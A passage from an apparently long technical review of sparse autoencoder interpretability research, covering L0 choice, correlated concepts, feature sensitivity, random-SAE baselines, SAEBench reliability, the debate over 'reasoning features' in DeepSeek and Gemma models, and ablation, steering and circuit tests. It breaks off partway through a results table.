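A probe for dates, or even a text search for years and months, would reveal the problem by finding all 200 dated questions and giving the correct figure of 60%. The decoder directions may also provide a clue, since "historical dates" and "dates" have a cosine similarity of 0.71 in this example, far higher than unrelated directions normally have.

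### Too few or too many active features

Researchers who train an SAE choose its L0, the average number of features active at each token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that a bad choice can blend features together. They built artificial activity from five known features, of which two were active on average. The first tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. Its versions of the other four features each took on some of the first feature's direction. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, they took on a negative amount of its direction.

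In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 learned blended features because they gave a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than the correct features (4.88). Setting L0 too low damaged all the features, while setting it too high also blended features but left many of them correct.

Such an SAE can carry a correlation from its own training text into a balanced benchmark. Dates and history often occur together in ordinary text. Say the "dates" feature has an activity of 1 for a date, plus 0.5 whenever the subject is history. Its score on the example benchmark is

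$$\frac{1.5 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4}{1.5 + 1 + 0.5} = 0.53$$

instead of 0.60. If history lowered the feature's activity by 0.5 instead, with a minimum of zero, the score would be 0.67. Either way, a difference in history skills has changed the score for dates, and stratifying the questions by difficulty would not repair the feature itself.

On real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that features were most useful for classification at an L0 of around 200, in SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for larger models. To detect a poor setting, they suggest measuring how much the decoder directions overlap on average:

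$$c_{\text{dec}} = \text{mean over pairs } i \neq j \text{ of } \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. Blended features have parts in common, so a bad L0 tends to raise this number. It was lowest at the true L0 in the artificial data, but on Gemma it stayed almost flat over a wide range. That makes it better at ruling out settings that are far too low than at finding the best one. Researchers can also repeat the ranking with SAEs of different L0. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope already offers SAEs with values from about 20 to 200.

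### Concepts that usually occur together

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used two real language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, to test the effect of correlated concepts. They generated about 383,000 sentences with known values for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area), and controlled how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained SAEs and probes on the models' activity for these sentences, then measured how strongly the best feature for each concept correlated with that concept on separate test sentences.

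Probes did clearly better than SAEs. The results for probes and SpADE, a type of SAE, stayed fairly steady until the correlation between the two concepts reached 0.5. Above that, most methods got worse, including the probes. SSAE, another type of SAE, held up until the correlation reached 1, where nothing in the data can separate the concepts.

Most features responded to only one concept, although steering a single feature tended to change several concepts at once. Most concepts were spread over many features, and classifiers that used SAE features kept improving until they had at least ten of them. One weakness could therefore fill ten rows of a ranked table and look like ten weaknesses. It could also be missing from the table if each of the ten features is active on fewer than the minimum number of questions.

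A probe for the whole concept avoids both problems. But the training data for a date probe needs to include non-historical texts with dates and historical texts without them, because a probe trained on ordinary text could learn the same blend of dates and history as the SAE.

### Silent features

A feature may be inactive even when its concept is present. Tian and colleagues tested for this by giving a language model 15 text excerpts on which a feature was active and asking for ten similar ones. They define the feature's sensitivity as the fraction of the new texts on which it is active.

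They applied this to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. To check that the new texts were good imitations, human raters looked at some on which the features had not activated. The raters judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of real examples.

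Only about 6% of the clearly interpretable features missed half or more of the similar texts. This is a serious problem for anyone who picks a few features out of thousands, though it matters little for a typical feature. The 6% figure may be an underestimate, because the test excluded rare features and those that needed more context than a short excerpt provides, which together made up 79% of the sample. Sensitivity, the share of similar texts that a feature detects, was lower in larger dictionaries. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million.

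The test uses a feature's examples rather than its label. Labels can be even less reliable. In early trials, adding automatic labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

In the example benchmark, suppose the "dates" feature is inactive on 80 of the 100 historical dates and active on all the other dates. The model's accuracy is 73% on questions where the feature is active and 54% where it is inactive. Dates therefore seem to help the model, but the feature has missed most of the dated history questions. Low sensitivity also weakens claims about what a benchmark leaves out. If a feature has a sensitivity of 0.2 and misses texts at random, it will be inactive on all of five relevant questions about a third of the time. To estimate sensitivity, researchers can write a few dozen texts that fit the label and count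 how many activate the feature.

### How much would random features achieve?

If an SAE's features are to explain a model, they should do better than random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* randomised the language model's weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE.

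The first experiment used artificial activity, which combined 3,200 known features in vectors of only 100 numbers. Four types of SAE each had the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. If real SAEs behave like this, a specialised exam could test many subjects that have no feature of their own, and a model's weakness in those subjects would appear under the label of a more common feature.

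The result depends on how many features there are relative to the number of dimensions. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, which had 50 features in 100 dimensions, an SAE with the right L0 recovered all 50. Nobody knows how many features a real model's residual stream contains, so we can't assume that either recovery rate holds for Llama or Gemma.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with part of each SAE fixed at or kept close to random values. One version had a fixed random decoder, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The third version came close to ordinary SAEs on every test. Its labels predicted activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE, and it did as well or better at editing facts such as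 which country a city is in.

This third version isn't very random, though. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part of size 0.6. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream has almost no overlap with any particular feature, so the learned part alone could give a similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature. The more heavily randomised versions did worse on most tests. An SAE with a random decoder accounted for 58% of the variation in the activity, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. It scored about 0.6 for editing facts, compared with about 0.73.

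The random encoder is the most relevant to a table of features ranked by accuracy, because the scores depend only on the encoder's output. About 30% of the features in this version had labels that predicted their activity with more than 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The best single feature for classifying texts by topics such as language or profession was right 65% of the time, compared with 70% for a trained SAE. With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any topic by chance. The labels of features from the partly random SAEs include "terms related to measurements and quantities" and "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines", which would seem plausible in a list of Llama's weaknesses.

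An SAE with a random encoder could therefore be another control in studies of performance. If its features predict errors on new questions about as well as the trained SAE's features do, the trained SAE has added little. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. This fits the evidence, since trained SAEs did better than the heavily randomised ones.

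### Can benchmarks identify a good SAE?

Researchers often choose an SAE by its results on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of these tests. He first ran each one five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed of the test. For each test, the spread of results shows how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable:

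| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Classification with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Removing a false correlation (SCR), 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Disturbing one class only (TPP), 50 features ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |

A single run of TPP can reliably separate two SAEs only if one has nearly double the average score of the other. Korznikov and colleagues ran the classification test on five datasets and found gaps of 0.001 to 0.07 between ordinary and partly random SAEs. The smaller gaps could be noise, and an ordinary SAE could be modestly better than a partly random one even when the two score the same on this test.

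SCR and TPP have a more basic fault. When Chanin ablated 500 features at a time, scores on both tests fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He recommends against using either.

The classification test with 113 datasets, which builds on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, was the best of the six, but even its scores did not easily separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and on several other tests a different variant scored best for each seed. In a study of performance differences, a good SAEBench score is therefore weak support for any one row of the results. Repeating the ranking with two or three SAEs that have similar scores is more informative, because it shows which weaknesses remain.

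### Features of the activity and features of the model

Even a perfect SAE might describe patterns in a model's activity that the model doesn't use. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the safety organisation Apollo Research distinguishes features of the activity, which describe its statistical patterns, from features of the model, which the model's later layers use. An SAE learns from the activity at one place in the model, so it has no information about how later layers use that activity.

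The post gives several examples in which the features of a model's activity differ from the features of the model itself. A pattern in the inputs will be present in the model's activity even if the model ignores it. Or a small network may use ten neurons to calculate the square of a number. Its output depends on only one direction in the space of those neurons, and training an SAE on their activity does not favour finding that direction. In a third example, if later layers read colour and shape separately, then "blue square" is a feature of the activity but not of the model.

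One reader of the post accepted the examples as ways of misreading activity but thought they didn't justify so sweeping a claim. The reader argued that a layer's activity is a good place to start because it contains all the information the model needs for its prediction. It does, but it also contains information the model doesn't need. Another reader pointed out that SAEs don't always combine features. The reply confirmed this with a case in which separate features are sparser. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, six separate features are active, compared with nine combined ones. It added that the post claimed only that an SAE at one layer can't show which arrangement the model uses, because the model need not use the sparsest.

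A further reply showed that gradients, which measure how the output changes when the activity changes, would help. In the example with the squared number, the useful direction appears in the gradients but can't be read off the activity itself. The post itself suggests methods that use gradients, several layers or the model's weights. These include transcoders, which Bohacek and colleagues used for Qwen3-4B, but the post expresses doubt that any current method handles all its examples.

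The argument does little to weaken the prediction claim, which can be true even if the model doesn't use the feature. It is a strong objection to the feature claim, though, because a low score is equally possible for a feature that no later layer uses. Repeating the analysis at other layers wouldn't show whether the model uses the feature, since the residual stream can carry information forward whether or not any layer uses it.

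Even a successful intervention could leave some doubt about what the model uses. If zeroing the "historical dates" feature reduced errors, that would show the feature contributes to them. But the model might use the subject and the date separately, and zeroing the feature would remove information about both. An SAE with separate "history" and "dates" features would let researchers zero one at a time.

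## Changing the text: do reasoning features track reasoning?

Researchers can check a feature's label by changing only the text they give the model. A feature for dates should become active when someone adds a date to a question, and stay active when the date's format changes. Two groups of researchers disagree about features for reasoning, and much of their disagreement concerns tests like these. One group found features in a DeepSeek model that seemed to mark moments of reasoning, and reported that amplifying them raised benchmark scores. The other group tested similar features on altered text and concluded that they mostly respond to wording.

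### Features near "wait" and "maybe"

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained to write a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before it answers. AIRI, the institute where the researchers work, lists "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as typical words in such traces. The researchers suspected that these words coincide with distinctive moments in the model's internal processing.

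To choose the words, they looked for ones that were much more frequent in traces by DeepSeek-R1, the larger reasoning model, than in reference solutions to the same problems. Using the same problems is a good control because it keeps mathematical vocabulary off the list. They then removed words that are common in books and picked ten of the rest by hand.

Their measure, ReasonScore, finds features that are active near these ten words:

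$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = r_i\,H_i^{\alpha} - o_i$$

Here $r_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all feature activity near the ten words, from two tokens before each word to three tokens after it, and $o_i$ is its share everywhere else. $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words, from 0 for a feature that responds to a single word to 1 for one that responds equally to all ten. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.7, so the first term is multiplied by 0.43 for a feature that responds equally to two of the ten words.

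They scored all 65,536 features of their SAE on 10 million tokens and read examples for the top 200. They judged that 46 of these followed one of three patterns: uncertainty, exploring other approaches, or reflecting on earlier steps. A high score can't show that a feature represents reasoning, because the score is designed to be higher for features that are active near the chosen words. $H_i$ screens out detectors of a single word, but a feature that responds to hedging words in general would still score well.

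### Longer answers and higher scores

Steering provides better evidence. Galichin and colleagues amplified each of the 46 features while the model solved MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy rose by at least half a point for nine features, fell by up to 4 points for eight, and changed little or fell by at most 2 points for the other 29. They then tested the nine best features, plus one that shortened answers, on AIME 2024 (30 harder competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). Their table gives results for seven of the ten. Without steering, the model scored 53.3% on AIME, 93.2% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on GPQA by majority vote over four answers. Its reasoning averaged 12,400, 3,900 and 7,900 tokens, respectively. Each cell below gives the change in accuracy from amplifying a feature, in percentage points, and then the change in reasoning length.

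| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61104 | +13.4, length −3% | +1.8, length −8% | +3.0, length −5% |
| 16441 | +6.7, length +13% | +1.8, length +5% | +4.0, length +5% |
| 25953 | +6.7, length +3% | +1.0, length +8% | +3.0, length +3% |
| 4395 | +3.4, length +19% | +2.2, length +5% | +2.0, length +8% |
| 46691 | +3.4, length +13% | +1.0, length +8% | +4.0, length +1% |
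| 16778 | +3.4, length +14% | +0.8, length +21% | +1.0, length +14% |
| 3942 | +3.4, length −10% | −0.2, length −13% | −3.5, length −15% |

The abstract reports a 2.2-point gain in accuracy and 20.5% longer traces, the largest changes on MATH-500, but these come from different features. Feature 4395 gave the accuracy gain with traces only 5% longer, while feature 16778 gave the longest traces with a gain of 0.8 points. Five features raised accuracy and lengthened the reasoning on all three benchmarks. Longer reasoning doesn't account for every gain, though, since the best result on AIME, 66.7%, came from feature 61104, which made the traces slightly shorter.

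Some of the gains could be noise. On AIME, a score of 66.7% means 20 of the 30 problems solved, compared with 16 for the baseline. All seven features are compared with that same baseline. If the unsteered model normally solves 18 problems and this was a poor run, only feature 61104 beat its normal score. The MATH-500 gains are also biased upward because the researchers chose the features using the same 500 problems. The table doesn't include a run with randomly chosen features, so it can't show that features near reasoning words work better than others.

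Galichin and colleagues also asked whether training for reasoning had created the features. They trained an SAE on the original Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary text, then continued training it after switching to the DeepSeek model, to reasoning traces, or to both. They counted a feature as present if any direction in the SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. None of the 46 features was present at the start or after switching only the model, and 4% were present after switching only the text. After both switches, 51% or 60% were present, depending on which came first.

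An SAE learns directions that are useful for the text it sees, so a feature's absence from the dictionary doesn't mean that the model lacks it. The SAE trained on the DeepSeek model with ordinary text contained none of the reasoning features, even though the model had already completed its reasoning training. This points to a problem with the researchers' conclusion that the features emerge only in models trained to reason.

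### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set out what a feature would have to do to count as a genuine reasoning feature:

- It is reliably active on reasoning in many subjects, and much less active on other text.
- It stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
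- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words or a different style.

They used contrastive selection to find candidate features. The reasoning texts came from s1K-1.1, which has 1,000 difficult maths problems with reasoning traces, and General Inquiry, which has about 6,000 questions on many subjects with written reasoning. The ordinary texts came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, papers and books. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they ranked features by Cohen's $d$, the difference in average activity between the two kinds of text divided by the spread of that activity, and took the top 100.

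This comparison is much looser than the one behind Galichin and colleagues' word list. A maths trace differs from a web page in topic, notation and its use of "I", as well as in reasoning, so many of the candidate features are likely to respond to something other than reasoning. This makes the comparison a fair test of common practice but a poor way to find the best reasoning features in an SAE.

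The top features did separate the two kinds of text. Their average $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main experiments, which used two Gemma 3 models and the DeepSeek model. In the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.85 and 1.02, higher than the DeepSeek model's 0.68 and 0.78. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the two models had different SAEs at different layers. But a model can clearly have features that distinguish reasoning text without being trained to reason.

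For the DeepSeek model, Ma and colleagues used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained. But they chose their 100 candidates by Cohen's $d$ rather than ReasonScore, so the candidates may not include any of the 46 features. The results are therefore evidence about their selection method, and only indirectly about those 46 features.

### Inserting trigger words

For the second criterion, the researchers listed the words on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They used 500 texts without insertions and 500 with them, all cut to 64 tokens. They inserted the words in eight ways, such as putting three at the front, scattering them, or adding pairs that often occur together. Each feature's result is its largest increase across the eight methods.

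The table combines their results for both datasets and all the layers they tested. The column headings give the size of the increase in Cohen's $d$.

| Model | Candidates | Large (0.8 or more) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 600 | 224 | 67 | 111 | 198 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 600 | 319 | 74 | 105 | 102 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 200 | 71 | 26 | 39 | 64 |
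| Llama 3.1 8B | 200 | 63 | 35 | 52 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 178 | 12 | 11 | 56 | 99 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 200 | 3 | 25 | 71 | 101 |

According to the abstract, 45% to 90% of candidates responded to inserted words across 22 configurations, but that range comes from only the 14 main configurations, which cover the first three models in the table. Including the other three models lowers the minimum to 43%, and including two runs with other ranking measures raises the maximum to 96%.

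"Responded" also covers increases of very different sizes. In the 14 main configurations, 44% of the 1,400 candidates had a large increase, 30% a medium or small one, and 26% little or none. If activity followed a bell curve, an increase of 0.2 would mean that a text with inserted words activates the feature more than a text without them 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the words had no effect. In the two Gemma 2 models, only 15 of 378 candidates had a large increase. The claim that these features mostly detect words is well supported for Gemma 3 4B and much less so for Gemma 2.

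Still, even the small increases are unlikely to be chance. With 500 texts in each group, a $d$ of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.002, so even taking the best of eight insertions would produce few false positives. In eight of the 14 main configurations, the inserted words separated the texts more sharply than real reasoning did, by average $d$. It is hard to call a feature a reasoning detector if three inserted words activate it more reliably than a solved maths problem does.

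A mean can exaggerate how closely inserted words reproduce the effect of reasoning text. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, mean feature activity was 417 on ordinary text, 550 with inserted words and 558 on reasoning text, so the words closed 94% of the gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the words closed only 36% of the gap. The features activated strongly on some texts with inserted words, but on the typical one their activity stayed well below the level for reasoning text. These features may respond partly to the words and partly to the surrounding text.

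### Counterexamples from another language model

Ma and colleagues next examined the features that had shown little or no increase. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro the words and passages that most activated each feature and asked it to guess what pattern the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was ordinary text containing the guessed pattern, which should activate a feature that responds only to that pattern. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that kept the meaning but avoided the pattern.

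In each round, Gemini wrote five ordinary texts and five paraphrases of reasoning passages, and the researchers ran each text through the model under study. An ordinary text counted as a counterexample if the feature's activity exceeded half the maximum it had reached on reasoning passages, and a paraphrase counted if the activity stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The researchers stopped after ten rounds, or sooner if they had three counterexamples of each kind. In an earlier version of the paper, Gemini wrote new reasoning text instead of paraphrasing. Paraphrasing is a better test because the original passage is known to activate the feature and the paraphrase changes mainly the wording.

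Two features in Gemma 3 4B responded to the phrase "First, I need to". One of them was as active on a calculation about lost stamps as on "First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs from dinner." The same feature was inactive on a paraphrase of the calculation that included "She lost 1 stamp so subtraction is the right step." This is persuasive evidence that the feature detects the phrase.

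None of the 248 features examined this way across the main configurations met the criteria. Gemini classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as responding to something other than reasoning. High-confidence classifications were least common for the DeepSeek model on maths traces, at 14 of 20 features. None of the 117 features from the three additional models met the criteria either.

Some counterexamples are less clear than the one about crumbs. The earlier version of the paper counts "deliberative planning" as reasoning, but one supposedly ordinary text begins a plan for a bookshelf with "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece", and the writer then looks for pre-drilled holes to find out. By that definition, a reasoning feature arguably should be active there.

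Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning. One original passage was a plan for answering a question on the ethics of AI, starting with training data. Its paraphrase only states a conclusion: "Ethical risks in AI development are most prominent in the data collection phase". A reasoning feature could reasonably be inactive on that text. Gemini wrote the texts and gave the final classification, so its criteria for reasoning affect both. Human raters who didn't know which texts had activated the feature could check whether each one contains reasoning.

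### Would any feature pass?

A determined attacker can find exceptions to almost any feature. Tian and colleagues found that features in SAEs with 65,000 entries were active on 92% to 94% of texts similar to their own examples. Suppose a good reasoning feature misses 7% of paraphrases at random. Gemini would write 50 paraphrases over ten rounds, with a 69% chance of at least three misses. A feature that works well for most purposes would therefore usually fail the third criterion, even without an attacker who can see what the feature responds to.

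The result of zero out of 248 is therefore less informative than it looks, and the speed of the failures is more informative. At the same 7% miss rate, the chance of at least three misses among the first ten paraphrases is 3%, yet about 75% of the 153 features with reported timing failed within two rounds. (The paper doesn't explain the difference between 153 and 248.) The 3% and 75% aren't directly comparable, because Gemini aims its paraphrases at a feature's weak points, but most of these features were clearly easy to defeat.

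Researchers could check how strict the test is by running it on features with a well-established meaning, such as one for French text or one for dates. If these also failed, failing the test would be little evidence that a feature doesn't track reasoning. The case against the reasoning features would be much stronger if the well-established features passed easily.

The paper's feature lists can also be checked against the first criterion without an attacker. That criterion requires a feature to work across subjects, so the maths traces and the general questions should select many of the same features. In the six Gemma 3 configurations, the two lists of 100 shared between 11 and 32 features, so most candidates were specific to one dataset, or at least ranked much lower on the other.

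The short texts limit what the study could find. According to the appendix, each trace was cut off after 64 tokens. The DeepSeek model's traces on MATH-500 averaged 3,900 tokens, so this would keep less than 2% of an average trace, mostly the restatement of the problem and the first plan. Features for checking a result or abandoning a failed approach would rarely activate in so short an excerpt. This may be why so many of the published examples involve phrases such as "First, I need to". The cutoff also leaves open how the features that Galichin and colleagues associate with reflection would perform, since a model usually reflects on its work later in the trace.

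Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that testing features one at a time is a limitation. A feature could respond to both a phrase and the reasoning around it, or the model could represent reasoning through a combination of many features. Researchers could test for a combination by training a classifier on many features at once and giving it the same altered texts. If the classifier still recognised reasoning in the paraphrased texts, the features together would contain information about reasoning even though no single feature did.

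### Why sparsity could favour a phrase

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect features for cues such as "wait". Reasoning traces repeat these cues, while the content varies with every problem. In their simplified model, the activity $h$ on a reasoning text has two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The cue always has the same direction $v_1$ and strength $a$. The content has strength $b$, and $g$ is a random vector with an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. All $k$ directions are at right angles to each other, and the SAE's dictionary contains all of them.

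The sparsity penalty $\lambda$ then takes $\lambda/2$ off the size of each activity and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps an activity of $\max(a - \lambda/2, 0)$. For the content, the researchers prove that the total squared activity that survives is on average at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{1}{u}\;e^{-u^2/2}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

As the content spreads over more directions, $u$ grows and this limit shrinks very quickly.

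With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, every activity loses 0.25. The cue falls from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56% of its squared size. If the content is spread over 100 directions, its typical activity in each is only 0.1, so nearly all of it disappears. The formula gives an upper bound of 1.4% on what remains, and an exact calculation gives 0.24%. If the same amount of content were spread over only four directions, 42% would remain.

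The researchers prove a similar result for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number $K$ of activities. The share of the content that survives is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$$

With five active features and 1,000 content directions, this is about 9%. Absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one, also results from sparsity, but the effect here occurs because the content occupies so many directions.

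The theorem depends heavily on the even spread. If each reasoning step instead used just one of the 100 directions at full strength, perhaps one for subtraction and another for checking units, it would keep 56% of its squared size, the same as the cue. SAEs are built on the assumption that a model's activity is made up of a few strong parts at a time, and the theorem assumes the opposite for the content of reasoning. The theorem also uses a fixed dictionary, whereas a real SAE learns its directions from data. It therefore explains how an SAE *could* end up with features for phrases and not for reasoning, but only the experiments can show whether this happens in a real SAE.

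### "Minimal changes" and a 24-point drop

Ma and colleagues ran a small steering test as well. They chose the three features with the highest Cohen's $d$ at layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B and amplified each one to see how accuracy changed:

| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The ICML abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* says that steering "yields minimal changes", and the lay summary says it has "little effect". Those phrases fit only feature 578. Steering with feature 1053 reduced the number of correct GPQA answers from 75 to 27 out of 198, and steering with feature 0 reduced it by 35. The main text more accurately reports "minimal changes or degradations".

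Random guessing on GPQA's four options would give about 25%, so both large drops put the model below chance. This suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. Strong steering in almost any direction might do the same, and the researchers tried only one strength and no random directions. The drops contradict the claim that steering had little effect, but they aren't evidence that Gemma needs these features to reason.

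They also don't contradict Galichin and colleagues, who found a gain of half a point or more for only nine of 46 features, in a different model, after trying several strengths on a sample of features. Three features chosen without such screening would probably not include a helpful one.

Ma and colleagues argue that steering is a poor test of whether a feature represents reasoning. They cite earlier work in which replacing a model's end-of-thinking marker with "wait" substantially raised accuracy on AIME-style problems. A feature that makes a model write "wait" could raise scores in the same way without representing reasoning. This is a good objection to the label "reasoning feature", but such a feature would still help explain a difference in performance, because the model would get more answers right when it was active.

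### What activates a feature and what it does

Inserting words and paraphrasing the text test which inputs activate a feature, but neither test measures whether the model's answer gets better or worse. A feature that activates only on the word "wait" could still prompt the model to check its work. A feature could also pass every test for reasoning without affecting the answer.

Researchers could learn more from the same altered texts by also grading the model's answers. Llama's low-scoring feature "Intuitive understanding and natural ease of use" would be a good one to test. They could add a harmless sentence containing "intuitive" to a few hundred ordinary questions, and a sentence of equal length without the word to copies of those questions. If the word activated the feature but accuracy was the same in both versions, the word and the feature's response to it would be unlikely causes of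 Llama's errors. The result wouldn't be conclusive, since a feature might do harm only when it is active on a crucial part of the question.

A drop in accuracy would support the text claim but would not settle the feature claim, because the word "intuitive" would activate many features at once and any of them could have lowered the score. Separating their effects requires changing one feature inside the model while keeping the text the same.

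## Changing the feature inside the model

An experimenter can change one feature without changing the text by pausing the model at the SAE's layer, editing the residual-stream vector, and running the remaining layers on the edited version. Because the question stays the same, any systematic change in the answers comes from the edit. Ablation and steering are edits of this kind. Attribution estimates the effect of an ablation without carrying it out, which makes it possible to search dictionaries with millions of features.

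### Ablation and steering

Let $h$ be the vector at one token, $z_i$ the activity of feature $i$, and $d_i$ the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. Zero ablation subtracts the feature's whole contribution:

$$h' = h - z_i\, d_i$$

Mean ablation sets the activity to its average over a large body of text, $\bar{z}_i$, instead of zero:

$$h' = h - (z_i - \bar{z}_i)\, d_i$$

If the "dates" feature has an activity of 3 at this token and an average of 0.1, zero ablation subtracts 3 units of its direction and mean ablation subtracts 2.9. The two methods hardly differ here because the feature is usually inactive, but they differ a lot for a feature with an activity near 3 on almost every token. Setting such a feature to zero gives the later layers inputs that were rare in training, and the model may make mistakes for that reason alone.

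Both formulas edit the original vector. Some experimenters instead replace it with an edited version of the SAE's reconstruction, which also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Their comparison run should use the unedited reconstruction, or they will count the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error as an effect of the feature.

Steering adds a chosen amount $c$ of the feature's direction, usually at every token:

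$$h' = h + c\, d_i$$

Ablation sets a feature's activity to zero, the lowest value it can have in a standard SAE. Steering with a negative $c$ can take it lower. For example, subtracting 10 units from a feature with an activity of 3 leaves −7. If errors then fall, the feature may have been causing them, or the opposite direction may have a helpful effect of its own.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

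Ablating the feature tests whether some of the model's errors depend on it (necessity), while steering tests whether adding it can make the model fail on questions it normally gets right (sufficiency). Showing that the effect is specific to this feature or this task also requires comparisons with other features and other tasks.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give formulas for these comparisons. They studied circuits, which are sets of model parts that together produce a behaviour, on six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each circuit they also ablated a random set of other parts, equal in number and type, and measured

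$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{random ablated}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{circuit ablated}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{nothing ablated}}}$$

If a model normally scores 80%, but scores 70% after a random ablation and 40% after ablating the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (70 − 40)/80, or 0.375. Without the random control, the 10-point drop from general damage would be attributed to the circuit. Ablating a feature suspected of causing errors should instead raise accuracy, and by more than a random ablation does.

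Li and Subramani's specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. For circuits made of large components (attention heads and MLP blocks), the gap was only 0.7 points with one attribution method and 5.4 with another. These components passed the necessity test on most tasks, but largely because every task depends on them. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but shared few neurons from one question to the next. Li and Subramani also report preliminary evidence that circuits made of features are no better on either specificity or recurrence across questions.

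A stricter test of sufficiency keeps the chosen features and ablates everything else. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used it on a grammar task in which the model has to choose between verb forms such as "has" and "have". Let $m$ be the model's average preference for the correct form. They define a circuit's faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}$$

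A node is either a feature or an error term, which holds whatever the SAE failed to rebuild at that point in the model. About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 accounted for most of Gemma 2 2B's. Accounting for half of the performance with single neurons took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the error terms from the residual stream badly disrupted both models, so the features alone were not sufficient. The researchers left the first third of each circuit intact because early features tend to respond to particular words, which differ between training and test sentences.

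### An ablation that raised accuracy

Marks and colleagues also give one of the clearest demonstrations that particular features affect a model's performance. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. On a balanced test set with men and women in both professions, the classifiers mostly followed gender. They then found the features that contributed most to the classifiers' output, judged by hand which were irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero, removing 55 of 67 features for Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 for Gemma 2 2B.

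| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, unchanged | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia-70M, random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
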